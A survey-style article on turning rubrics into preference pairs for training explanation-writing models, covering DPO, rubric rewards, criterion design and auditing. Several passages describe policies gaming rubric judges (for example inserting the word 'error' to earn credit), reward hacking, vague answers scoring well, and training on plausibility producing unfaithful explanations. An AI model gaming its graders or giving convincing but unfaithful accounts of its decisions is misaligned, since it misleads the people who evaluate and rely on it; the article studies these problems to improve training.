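# Building preference data for explanations from rubrics: methods, gaming and evidence of real improvement

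## Rubrics, preference pairs and how a model learns from them

Developers often train language models partly on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. An algorithm adjusts the model to favour answers like the better one. People used to supply most of these labels, but another language model can supply them using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for what a good answer contains and avoids. Rubrics suit tasks with no single correct output, such as explanation. An explanation is a text meant to make a reader understand why something is so, why an answer is right or wrong, or why someone made a decision.

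Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and asks why that is wrong. Here are two explanations.

> Explanation A: You added the tops together and the bottoms together, which treats halves and thirds as if they were the same size. If you cut both into sixths first, a half is three sixths and a third is two sixths, so together they make five sixths.

> Explanation B: Wrong. Fractions need a common denominator before you add them, so the answer is 5/6. You can see 2/5 must be wrong because it is less than 1/2.

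Both are true. A small rubric separates them:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the student's error | 3 | met | not met |
| Says why adding the bottoms fails | 3 | met | not met |
| Gives the correct sum | 2 | met | met |
| Offers a check on the answer | 1 | not met | met |
| Avoids unrelated material | 1 | met | met |
| Weight earned | 10 | 9 | 4 |

Each row above the total is a criterion. The judge, a language model that some papers call a verifier, reads an explanation and marks each criterion as met or not met. A earns 9 of the 10 points and B earns 4, so A becomes the chosen text and B the rejected one. The question and its two labelled texts form a preference pair, and the model that will learn from it is the policy. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state the rule formally in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. When two responses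 to the same prompt are scored under the same rubric, the one with the higher weighted score wins, and equal scores are a tie.

*The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the rubric, which is the standard, from the judge, which is the evaluator. A judge can score without a rubric, and two judges can score the same rubric row differently. For example, a lenient judge might wrongly decide that B's remark about common denominators explains why adding the denominators fails. B would then earn 7 points, which is still fewer than A, so the label would not change.

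That may be part of why preference labels tend to be more reliable than the rubric marks behind them. Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's marks by hand on 100 responses. They agreed with 90.9% of the marks by weight, and with 96.0% of its verdicts on which of two responses was better. The second figure somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy, because their benchmark deliberately mixes full-score answers with very poor ones. The disagreements were concentrated in soft criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity, which matter a lot in explanations.

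### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a widely used way to train on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it to replace a longer procedure, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against that model. They began from the Bradley–Terry model of preference, where the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between two hidden rewards. They then rewrote the reward in terms of the policy itself, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels, and the loss that remains needs no reward model:

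$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen text and $y_l$ the rejected text.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the fixed dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole text $y$ after the prompt.
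- $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage.
- $g(y)$ is the text's gain: how far its log-probability has risen above the reference model's figure, or fallen below it if $g(y)$ is negative.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ sets how much a given departure from the reference model counts.

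Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default. Thinking Machines' current guide, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, recommends starting with the same value and notes that higher values are more conservative.

For the fractions pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$, because the policy and the reference model are identical before the first update, so both ratios equal 1 and both logarithms equal 0. If explanation A then gains 5 nats (units of natural logarithm) on explanation B during training, the odds of A against B become $e^5$, or about 148, times what they were under the reference model. The number inside $\sigma$ is now $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$. If A had lost 5 nats to B instead, the loss would have risen to about 0.974. With $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used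 for summarization, the same 5-nat gain lowers the loss to about 0.079. A high $\beta$ is conservative in the sense that moving the policy further would then reduce the loss very little.

The same arithmetic gives the size of each update. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are scaled by $\beta$ times a weight between 0 and 1, which is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the rejected text above the chosen one. For the fractions pair at $\beta = 0.1$, the combined factor starts at 0.05. It falls to about 0.038 once A is 5 nats ahead, and would be about 0.062 if A were 5 nats behind.

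The loss depends only on how much A's log-probability rises relative to B's. A can gain 5 nats on B by becoming 5 nats more likely while B stays the same, or by becoming 2 nats less likely while B becomes 7 nats less likely. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the policy has become more likely to write explanations like A.

### What the label leaves out

That formula contains no criterion, weight or score. The rubric was used only to decide which text went into which slot, so scores of 9 and 8 would have produced the same pair as scores of 9 and 4. Five yes-or-no criteria allow 32 sets of marks for one explanation and 1,024 for two, and the label keeps one bit of this. It doesn't show that B did better on one row because it offered the student a check and A did not. As Xie and colleagues point out, one can recover the preference from the marks but not the reverse.

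The two texts also differ in ways the rubric doesn't mention. A is longer (47 words to B's 28), spells its fractions out in words, and opens by describing what the student did, whereas B opens with "Wrong." DPO raises the probability of A as a whole relative to B as a whole, and the pair doesn't show whether A was preferred for its accuracy, length or tone. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this attribution ambiguity in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*. Their example is a preferred answer that cites primary sources, explains them more clearly and is also longer. A difference such as length or tone is a confounder when it is not the one the pair is meant to teach.

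A single pair cannot show the policy which difference between the two explanations matters, but a large collection might. If nearly all the chosen explanations name the student's error but only some are long, learning to name the error lowers the policy's loss much more than learning to write at length. The policy can't separate the two if they go together throughout the data, and there are reasons to expect that they will. A text that meets more criteria is usually longer, and the judge may also favor length. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists a tendency to score longer responses higher among the known faults of model judges. Adding more pairs with the same correlation would only reinforce it.

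*RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the rubric's text to the prompt for both responses during DPO and leaves the pairs, labels and loss unchanged. Every pair includes the rubric for the first tenth of training. The share of pairs that include it then declines smoothly, reaching zero for the last tenth, so that the finished model works without it. On a probe of 7,253 pairs, the gradients with and without the rubric had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction, so the added text changes what the policy learns from a given pair. It is less clear whether the change is an improvement, since the method did better than ordinary DPO on some benchmarks and worse on others, depending on the model and dataset.

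### Fixed pairs and online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning keeps the judge at work throughout training. The policy writes fresh responses, the judge scores them against the rubric, and the score itself is the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define it as the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

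Here $\hat{y}$ is the policy's response, $k$ is the number of criteria and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The value of $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Explanation A would receive a reward of 0.9 and explanation B a reward of 0.4.

*RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally, so the reward is the fraction of criteria met. A would then score 0.8 and B 0.6. The preference pair would be the same under either scheme, but the gap between the rewards would shrink from 0.5 to 0.2. Some rubrics also list faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives each fault a negative weight, and a response that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of that weight. Dividing the total by the sum of all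 absolute weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

All three papers either build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or list it as an option. In GRPO, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt (16 in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues). An update then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses a rubric judge for both DPO and GRPO. For DPO, the judge finishes scoring before training starts. The policy writes eight candidates per instruction, and the judge scores each of them twice. The best and the worst become a pair if their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by more than 0.05. For GRPO, the judge scores every response during training, as the policy produces it.

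Online training doesn't normally show the policy the rubric either. The policy gets one number per response, so a high reward doesn't identify the criterion that earned it. But unlike a fixed set of preference pairs, online training scores the responses the policy currently produces, so it can correct new faults. If the policy starts padding its explanations without naming the student's error, a competent judge withholds the credit and the padding earns no reward.

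The same feedback reinforces outputs that happen to exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts to it. Suppose a judge credits "names the student's error" whenever the word "error" appears. Online training can reward the policy for using the word, so that it does so more and more often. With fixed pairs, the judge mislabels some of the data, but the policy can pick up the habit only to the extent that the existing texts show it. Findings about rubric gaming in online training are therefore good evidence about which mistakes judges make, since those mistakes would corrupt pair labels too, but weaker evidence about how quickly a policy trained with DPO would exploit them.

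One weakness of fixed pairs is that their texts may look little like what the policy would write. Thinking Machines advises a light round of supervised training first, or collecting preferences on the policy's own outputs. A developer who repeats that collection as the policy changes moves closer to the online setting and its opportunities for gaming.

### Where the rubric enters, and a short history

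A rubric can shape preference pairs at three points, most directly when it is used to label existing texts. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) takes the highest-scoring candidate as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, then drops ties and any pair whose lengths differ by more than 100 words. The length limit is a crude guard against length as a confounder.

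The rubric can also guide the writing of the responses. *EvoLM* (2026) describes three ways of building pairs. In one, the model writes the preferred response with the rubric in its prompt and the other response without it. The label then records which response was written with the rubric, and there is no guarantee that the preferred one meets more of the criteria unless someone scores both.

The rubric can also determine which prompts to use. The criterion "Names the student's error" teaches a model nothing on a question where no student has made an error. In criterion-first synthesis, Wang and colleagues start by generating prompts for which a given criterion should matter.

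Training from written standards predates the current use of the word "rubric". *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmful output with a short list of principles that a model applied. *UltraFeedback* (2023) had GPT-4 rate four completions at a time on written scales from 1 to 5, and a version reduced to pairs remains a standard dataset for DPO. Both used the same standards for every prompt. Wolfe finds it hard to credit any single paper with the move to rubrics, which happened gradually as the instructions given to model judges grew more detailed. In 2025 prompt-specific rubrics became training rewards. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. By the middle of 2026 the literature was large enough for several surveys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of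 rubrics in multimodal models and autonomous agents, and treats preference pairs as an indirect way to train a policy on a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) connects rubrics to the earlier constitutions by modelling a constitution as a probability distribution over possible criteria, and a prompt's rubric as a draw from that distribution conditioned on the prompt.

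## Writing criteria for a good explanation, and what they leave out

The fractions rubric could reasonably have used other criteria. *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents a rubric for feedback on wrong answers in school mathematics, in which a message loses a mark for revealing the correct answer. Explanations A and B both give the sum, so both would lose that mark, but under the fractions rubric both earn two points for including the sum. A student who is about to try again may learn more by working out the sum, while someone checking a finished worksheet needs to see it.

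### Where criteria come from

Experts are the obvious people to write the criteria, since they know which omissions matter. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) call expert-written rubrics the gold standard, but note that a single dataset can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. Experts also don't always write usable criteria. *Rubricon* leaves one benchmark's chemistry tasks out of its tests because some of the experts' criteria were vague or hedged, or demanded inconsistent numerical precision.

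A less expensive method uses reference answers. An expert writes one good explanation, and a language model turns its contents into criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues tested a similar method with a model that other researchers had trained to write rubrics. They gave it the prompt alone, then added example answers and any expert material in the dataset. They ranked eight answers to each task under the resulting rubrics and compared the order with that from the experts' rubric, using a rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). On the two benchmarks with expert material, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and from 0.17 to 0.28. On the two with only example answers, it rose on one and fell on the other. This suggests that the expert material helped, though the test didn't isolate its effect.

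Incidental features of the reference can turn into requirements. For example, Explanation A cuts both fractions into sixths, and a careless criterion might require sixths and fail an explanation that used a number line.

Published standards have the advantage that they weren't written with a particular model in mind. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) used the quality of feedback scale from the Classroom Assessment Scoring System, which observers use to rate lessons. The scale runs from 1 to 7 and covers, among other things, whether teachers build on students' thinking and clear up misunderstandings. But observers rate fifteen minutes of a lesson, including voices and gestures, rather than a paragraph of text. When nine language models rated transcripts on this scale, the best one missed the expert's rating by 1.02 points on average, while guessing the median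 every time would have missed by 0.96. Some of that error may come from the experts' ratings, since only one expert rated each segment. Still, a respected standard is of little use for labelling preference pairs if the judge can't apply it to text.

For *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) collected candidate properties of good explanations from 11 publications and three interviews, then asked 17 readers to rate 43 specific versions of them. Twenty-two became recommendations and four became things to avoid, such as emojis and irrelevant advertising. The final guideline covers relevance, brevity, structure, tone and readability, but not correctness. That was sensible in their setting, because developers supplied the facts and the model helped with the wording. Used as a rubric for preference pairs, the same list could favor a well-phrased false explanation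 over a clumsy true one.

Researchers can derive criteria from existing preferences without asking anyone to list them. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a language model a prompt and its responses in order of preference, and asks for criteria that explain the order. The model writes hard rules, which are explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, which are qualities the prompt leaves unstated. If a prompt asks for a character sketch in fewer than two paragraphs, the paragraph limit is a hard rule and a consistent tone is a principle. The same model then judges the responses using the new rubric, and *OpenRubrics* keeps the rubric for a pair only if the verdict matches the existing label.

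Two models are then trained on the surviving rubrics, one to write criteria from the prompt alone and the other to judge with those criteria. The pair averaged 70.1 on a set of preference benchmarks, against 57.7 when the same base model did both jobs without this training.

The filter keeps any rubric that reproduces the label, whatever the reason for the label. If the preferred explanations in a dataset tend to be long, a criterion such as "covers the topic in depth" will pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry over biases from the data and models behind them. Many of the preferences came from models, including the UltraFeedback ratings and the rankings of science and medical answers. A developer who uses such criteria to label new pairs is partly extending old preferences to new prompts. Hard rules are less prone to this problem because a developer can check them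 against the prompt, but a question like "why is that wrong?" contains hardly any, so most of the criteria for a good explanation would have to come from the principles.

Tkachenko and colleagues compared the published OpenRubrics generator with their own pipeline. The generator was nearly as good at picking the response people preferred (57.5% against 59.8%) but much worse at ranking answers as experts' rubrics do (correlations of 0.07 to 0.28, against 0.39 to 0.52). One would expect this from criteria learned from preferences. However, the comparison is uneven because their pipeline used a much stronger model and also saw example answers.

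### Rubrik's CUBE

The most developed general rubric for explanations is Rubrik, which Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Rubrik's Cube*. They drew candidate qualities from education, linguistics, cognitive science and research on explainable AI, and kept the ones they could define and apply across tasks. They tested the rubric on CUBE, a dataset named after its four tasks: commonsense reasoning, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay scoring. In every task, the writer answers a multiple-choice question and explains the choice.

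Rubrik sorts explanations into three types. Each type includes everything in the one before it.

| Type | Components it must contain | Dimensions it must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | An action (the choice made) and a reason | Grammaticality, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
| Justification | The same, plus evidence | The same six, plus plausibility |
| Argument | The same, plus emotional appeals or qualifiers such as "presumably" | The same seven, plus stance clarity |

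Some of the dimensions sound alike. Cohesion concerns linking words and phrases, while coherence concerns whether the ideas make sense together. Word choice is about how the writer phrases things for a given audience, and appropriateness is about what the writer chooses to tell them. Plausibility applies only to the evidence, which has to fit the context and general knowledge. For example, a writer who says that Jack will pick the cheese could plausibly cite the passage's mention of his fondness for mozzarella, but not the fact that the writer is also named Jack and loves cheese. Stance clarity is whether the writer's attitude is unambiguous.

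The evaluator works down the table from the top, answering yes or no at each step. An explanation that lacks an action or a reason has no type, and the evaluation stops. An explanation with both is at least a commentary, and the evaluator checks it on the first six dimensions. If it fails any of them, it is a bad commentary and the evaluation stops. Otherwise the evaluator looks for evidence, checks whether it is plausible, and then does the same for arguments. The result is a type and a label of good or bad.

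This order matters for building preference pairs. An explanation with excellent evidence but one redundant sentence is rated a bad commentary, and the evidence never counts. Two explanations can also easily receive the same result, which gives no preference between them.

CUBE contains 26,420 explanations. Six language models each explained 4,000 questions, and seven people explained some or all of a subset of 440. Two expert evaluators and GPT-4o rated 920 explanations, GPT-4o alone rated another 4,140, and the rest have no rating. Among the 920, bad explanations were rare and mostly commentaries, as expected from a procedure that stops at the first failure. About 97% of the bad commentaries by open models and 99% of those by closed models failed on conciseness. People's bad explanations more often failed on coherence.

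The finding depends on a strict definition of conciseness. An explanation fails if it has any redundant, irrelevant or excess sentence, and repeating details from the question counts as redundant. In one of Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' examples, an explanation fails because it restates what happens in the chosen option, while one that only says the option "accurately reflects the sequence of events" passes. They specify an audience of language-processing researchers, who have the question in front of them and don't need it repeated. A student might well find the failing version more helpful. The result is good evidence that models repeat themselves, but weaker evidence that repetition is the main problem with their explanations.

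Rubrik also doesn't assess whether an explanation is true. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues say they don't intend it to, and they kept explanations of wrong answers. On essay scoring, the models chose the right grade only 48% of the time, yet few of their explanations counted as bad.

They considered clarity but dropped it as too vague because they found no definition they could apply. This was defensible because clarity was among the soft criteria on which Xie and colleagues most often disagreed with GPT-4o. But clarity is probably the first thing most readers want from an explanation. Cohesion, coherence and conciseness cover parts of it, but a text can satisfy all three and still confuse its reader. Dropping clarity favored criteria that evaluators can mark consistently, which are not always the most important ones.

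### Reasons that the text cannot show

An explanation has fidelity, which other researchers call faithfulness, if it reports the reasons that actually produced the model's answer. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues also dropped this criterion as too task-specific, because it concerns the internal workings of AI models.

Adding a criterion for whether an explanation gives the model's real reasons would not have helped, because nobody can judge this from the text. Suppose two models give an essay a B and write identical explanations, citing its simple vocabulary and abrupt ending. The first model's grade depended on those features, while the second's depended only on the essay's length. A judge that reads the essay and the explanation has the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for giving the explanations different marks, however many criteria the rubric contains.

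Faithfulness hardly matters for the fractions question, because the explanation is about arithmetic and a reader can check it without knowing how the model arrived at it. It matters when the explanation is about the model's own decision, such as a grade or a rejected application.

Testing for it requires changing the input and seeing whether the decision changes. Bueno and colleagues did this with the lesson transcripts. They asked each of the nine language models to rate a transcript and, in a separate prompt, to list the ten sentences that most influenced the rating. They then deleted those sentences one at a time and had the model rate what was left. Deleting all ten lowered the rating by an average of 0.39 points on the seven-point scale for Qwen3 235B, the most sensitive model, and by 0.03 for Mistral Small, the least sensitive. For three of the models, they also deleted random sentences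 of similar length, which had even less effect. The listed sentences therefore had some influence on the ratings, but not much for most models.

Bueno and colleagues conclude that language models' rationales are unreliable as faithful justifications. They contrast these rationales with Shapley values, which estimate each sentence's contribution to a score, and which they computed for eight smaller, specially trained models. But the average change per deletion was almost the same for both groups, about 0.018 points for the smaller models and 0.017 for the language models. The averages also let rises and falls cancel out, so a model that correctly listed some sentences that raised its rating and others that lowered it could appear unaffected by their deletion. The experiment also tested lists of sentences, which are much simpler than written explanations. It gives good reason not to take a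 model's account of its own rating on trust, but it doesn't show how often such accounts are wrong.

Training on plausibility could make this worse. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that treating plausibility as a mark of a good explanation might encourage deception, and for that reason they limited the criterion to evidence. If the chosen text in each pair is the more convincing account of a decision, the policy learns to write convincing accounts, whether or not they match how it decides.

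Checking the chosen texts for faithfulness beforehand wouldn't fully solve the problem, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on which model gives it. Suppose a large model grades an essay and explains the grade faithfully, and a developer uses its explanation as the chosen text for a smaller policy. The policy then learns to give the large model's reasons, though it may have reached its own grade in another way.

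### Why human teachers score below models

If a rubric measures good teaching, experienced teachers should score well on it. In the feedback study by Scarlatos and colleagues, mathematics teachers' messages averaged 0.73 out of 1, and GPT-4's averaged 0.94. The table gives the share of messages that met each criterion. The last column is for Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, before any training on the task.

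| Criterion | Teachers | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no incorrect statement | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Does not reveal the answer | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Suggests how to improve | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Identifies the student's error | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Has an encouraging tone | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall score | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

A later study, *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap in tutoring dialogues, with human tutors averaging 6.97 out of 10 and GPT-4o averaging 9.40. The human tutors were crowd workers playing a role, and another model played the students. The human tutors were as accurate as GPT-4o and gave away the answer about as rarely. But they correctly identified the student's mistake in 58% of their turns, compared with 92% for GPT-4o, and offered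 a useful hint in 49%, compared with 96%.

One explanation is that people leave out useful things. A third of the teachers' messages suggested no way to improve, and a student told only that an answer is wrong may not know what to try next. Teachers who write thousands of short messages presumably don't put everything helpful into each one. The comparison was also uneven. The teachers wrote without the rubric in mind, which Scarlatos and colleagues give as the main reason for their lower scores, while GPT-4 had a version of it in its prompt. GPT-4o also had the criteria in its prompt. The scores therefore partly measure how well a writer follows criteria that only the models had. In both studies, the model that wrote the text also judged it.

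The other explanation is that the rubric rewards things that good teachers leave out. Tone is the clearest case, accounting for more than half of the difference between the teachers and GPT-4 in the table. Without it, the gap between their average marks would fall from 0.21 to 0.11. Yet Llama 2 met the tone criterion every time, while making incorrect statements in more than a third of its messages. A short, direct correction may be kind without sounding encouraging. GPT-4 may also have marked the teachers too low on tone. In a sample of 80 messages, it gave the tone mark to only 28% of those that human annotators considered positive.

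In one example from the feedback study, a student compares two shares of marbles, 1/4 and 6/8, and concludes that one person has twice as many as the other. The teacher points out that the student looked only at the denominators, and suggests simplifying 6/8. GPT-4 praises the effort, tells the student to simplify the ratios, and ends with more encouragement, but never explains the student's mistake. Scarlatos and colleagues observe that GPT-4 often avoids mistakes by being vague, which earns high scores under their rubric.

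The dialogue study offers similar tentative evidence: human tutors' turns often did better than GPT-4o's at eliciting a correct reply from a simulated student, which Scarlatos and colleagues attribute to the human turns being shorter. A tutor can also save a hint for the next turn, but a rubric that scores each turn separately gives no credit for waiting.

Both explanations are probably right, but about different criteria. The missing suggestions look like real omissions, at least in one-off messages, while the tone criterion reflects house style more than teaching. A similar mismatch appears outside tutoring. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians, Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers did not score highly under the experts' own criteria. People listing what a good answer could contain may ask for more than people writing one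 choose to include.

### An older argument about preset criteria

Education researchers were debating what criteria leave out long before language models became judges. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading*, described how university teachers' overall judgements can differ from the grades their criteria produce. A teacher may find a piece of work brilliant even though it doesn't stand out on each criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them. Criteria also overlap, so teachers can't always judge them separately. A quality that nobody listed may be decisive for a particular piece, but a teacher who sticks to the list has to ignore it.

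The fractions rubric has this problem. A third explanation might include the question "Could half a pizza plus a third of a pizza be less than half a pizza?" This would be a good way to make the student doubt 2/5, but it would earn points only for offering a check and staying on topic. A criterion for such questions would fix this case but reward needless questions elsewhere. Sadler's argument suggests that no list of criteria, however long, will always match a good teacher's judgement.

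*Assessment as Learning?* (Torrance, 2007) describes how clear objectives and intensive coaching helped more learners in post-secondary education and training in England to meet the requirements. Torrance argued that these practices also risked removing the challenge of learning and replacing learning with "criteria compliance". The tutors and students were acting sensibly, since meeting the criteria earned the qualification. Preference training creates a comparable incentive, even though the policy is never given the criteria, because the preferred text in every pair is the one that meets more of them, whether or not a reader would learn more from it.

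### Auditing the criteria

A developer can find some weaknesses in a rubric before using it to label anything. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) starts by having three models check the wording of each criterion. They check whether it covers a single behaviour, has consistent conditions, is concrete enough to apply and has a clear scope. They also check whether a judge can assess it from the prompt, the response and any supplied context. Faithfulness would fail this last check.

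They then measure how many independent qualities the criteria capture and how often the criteria apply. Applicability is the average share of a rubric's criteria that are relevant to a prompt. For independence, they analyse the scores for each criterion across many prompts and use the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix to estimate how many separate directions the scores vary in. If explanations that name the student's error nearly always also say why adding the bottoms fails, those two criteria measure almost the same quality. Together they are worth 6 of the 10 points in the fractions rubric, so that one quality would decide most labels.

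Roy and colleagues compared six ways of producing a reusable rubric. AgentEval starts from a task description, and the other five, including their own method, start from preference data. The applicability and independence scores in the table come from tests on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is how often a judge using the rubric agreed with the preference label, averaged over four datasets. AutoRule, the sixth method, had an accuracy of 68.2%.

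| Method | Criteria | Applicability | Independent qualities | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 4 | 82% | 3 | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 4 | 63% | 4 | 67.5% |
| CritiQ | 9 | 75% | 7 | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3% | 10 | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, first version | 20 | 58% | 15 | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, repaired for accuracy | 20 | 34% | 11 | 68.6% |

Rubrics that are otherwise very different have almost the same accuracy. Auto-Rubric has the highest accuracy, although fewer than one of its 20 criteria applies to a typical prompt. A judge can often pick the preferred response without much help, so good agreement with the labels doesn't prove that the criteria helped the judge choose.

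The last two rows show what can happen when a developer improves a rubric for accuracy alone. Roy and colleagues kept only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher. This filter typically removes length, because many pairs differ in length but the longer response is preferred only about half the time. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points, but the remaining criteria applied to fewer prompts and captured fewer qualities. A rubric for explanations could lose a criterion that matters a great deal for a small share of questions.

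*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) measured how much a rubric's quality affects the judge. It used pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive style. A model wrote five rubrics for each pair, GPT-5 graded them, and the study kept 300 pairs with at least one good rubric and one poor one. Qwen3-8B chose the better response 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one, which is no better than guessing. With a rubric picked at random, it was right 62.4% of the time. Tulu3-8B was right 50.3% of the time without a rubric, 58.5% with a good one and 39.6% with a poor one.

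These figures overstate what careful writing alone could achieve. GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better response from the worse, so a "good" rubric was one that already pointed towards the right answer. A developer labelling new pairs doesn't have that answer to check against. Poor rubrics are still a serious concern, because a bad criterion can lead a judge to the wrong label when it would have chosen correctly on its own.

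To limit this, Kawabata and Sugawara train the judge to reject rubrics. They first measure how strongly the judge favors the correct label $l$ over the wrong label $\bar{l}$, given a prompt with two responses $c$ and a rubric $r$:

$$m(r) = \log p(l \mid c, r) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid c, r)$$

A positive margin means the judge favors the correct response. A rubric counts as helpful if its margin is positive and larger than the margin without a rubric, and as misleading if its margin is negative and smaller than the margin without one. The rubric writer is trained with DPO on pairs of helpful and misleading rubrics, and the judge is trained to classify a rubric as helpful or misleading. When the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, the system discards it and the judge decides without one.

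On a benchmark of this type, the training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 81.3% to 87.8%. Without it, adding the model's own rubrics left accuracy at 81.3%. The method defines a helpful rubric as one that leads to the existing label, so it inherits any bias in the labels, as OpenRubrics does. It also can't make up for a weak model writing the rubrics. Across four benchmarks, the method raised Tulu3-8B's average from 55.0% to 58.3%, while rubrics from a model four times larger raised the average to 70.4%.

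## Making pairs by scoring a pool of explanations

A developer who has settled on a rubric can turn it into preference pairs in five steps:

1. Collect several explanations for each prompt, from the policy, other models or people.
2. Have a judge mark each explanation on every criterion, ideally more than once, and combine the marks into a score.
3. Pair high-scoring explanations with low-scoring ones for the same prompt.
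4. Drop ties, and usually near-ties.
5. Train the policy on the remaining pairs, usually with DPO.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses the simplest version of the third step, taking the highest-scoring response to each instruction as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. This procedure only selects among existing texts, so its results depend heavily on the pool. For example, if no candidate names the student's error, the chosen explanation won't either, whatever the scoring rule.

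### Feedback on wrong answers in mathematics

The feedback study by Scarlatos and colleagues is an early example of the whole procedure applied to explanations, and it reports each stage in enough detail to follow. Its models are out of date, so its scores don't show what a current model could do. The data were 1,418 middle-school multiple-choice questions from Eedi, a mathematics learning platform. Each question had three wrong options, and teachers had written a feedback message for each one. The policy was Llama 2 7B.

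The judge, GPT-4, answered five yes-or-no questions about each message, giving a short reason before each answer. The answers became five marks, each 1 or 0:

- $y_C$: the message makes no incorrect statement and is relevant to the question and the student's answer.
- $y_R$: it does not directly reveal the correct answer.
- $y_S$: it makes a suggestion that would guide the student towards the correct answer.
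- $y_D$: it correctly points out the student's error or misconception.
- $y_P$: it has a positive, encouraging tone.

The score is the average of the five marks, multiplied by the mark for correctness:

$$s = y_C \times \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k \in \{C,\,R,\,S,\,D,\,P\}} y_k$$

An incorrect message therefore scores 0, even if it meets the other criteria. A correct one scores 0.2, plus 0.2 for each other criterion it meets.

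Each wrong answer had four candidate messages. A teacher wrote one, Codex (an OpenAI model for programming) wrote two from different sets of examples, and GPT-3.5 wrote one without examples. Scarlatos and colleagues wanted some bad messages in the pool, so they withheld the worked solutions from the models to make mistakes more likely.

Four messages can form up to six pairs. If they score 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the first beats the other three and the second beats the last two, which makes five pairs. The last two tie, so they don't form a pair.

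### Hard negatives from other wrong answers

Scarlatos and colleagues then added three pairs for each wrong answer without using a judge. In each pair, the chosen text was the teacher's message for that answer. The rejected text was a teacher's message for one of the other two wrong answers to the same question, or for an answer to a random question.

Suppose one student gets 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, and another gets 1/6 by multiplying. "You multiplied the fractions instead of adding them" is good feedback for the second student but wrong for the first. For the first student, it is a hard negative, meaning a rejected text that closely resembles a good one. It uses the right numbers and sounds like a teacher, so rejecting it requires the policy to identify how the first student got 2/5.

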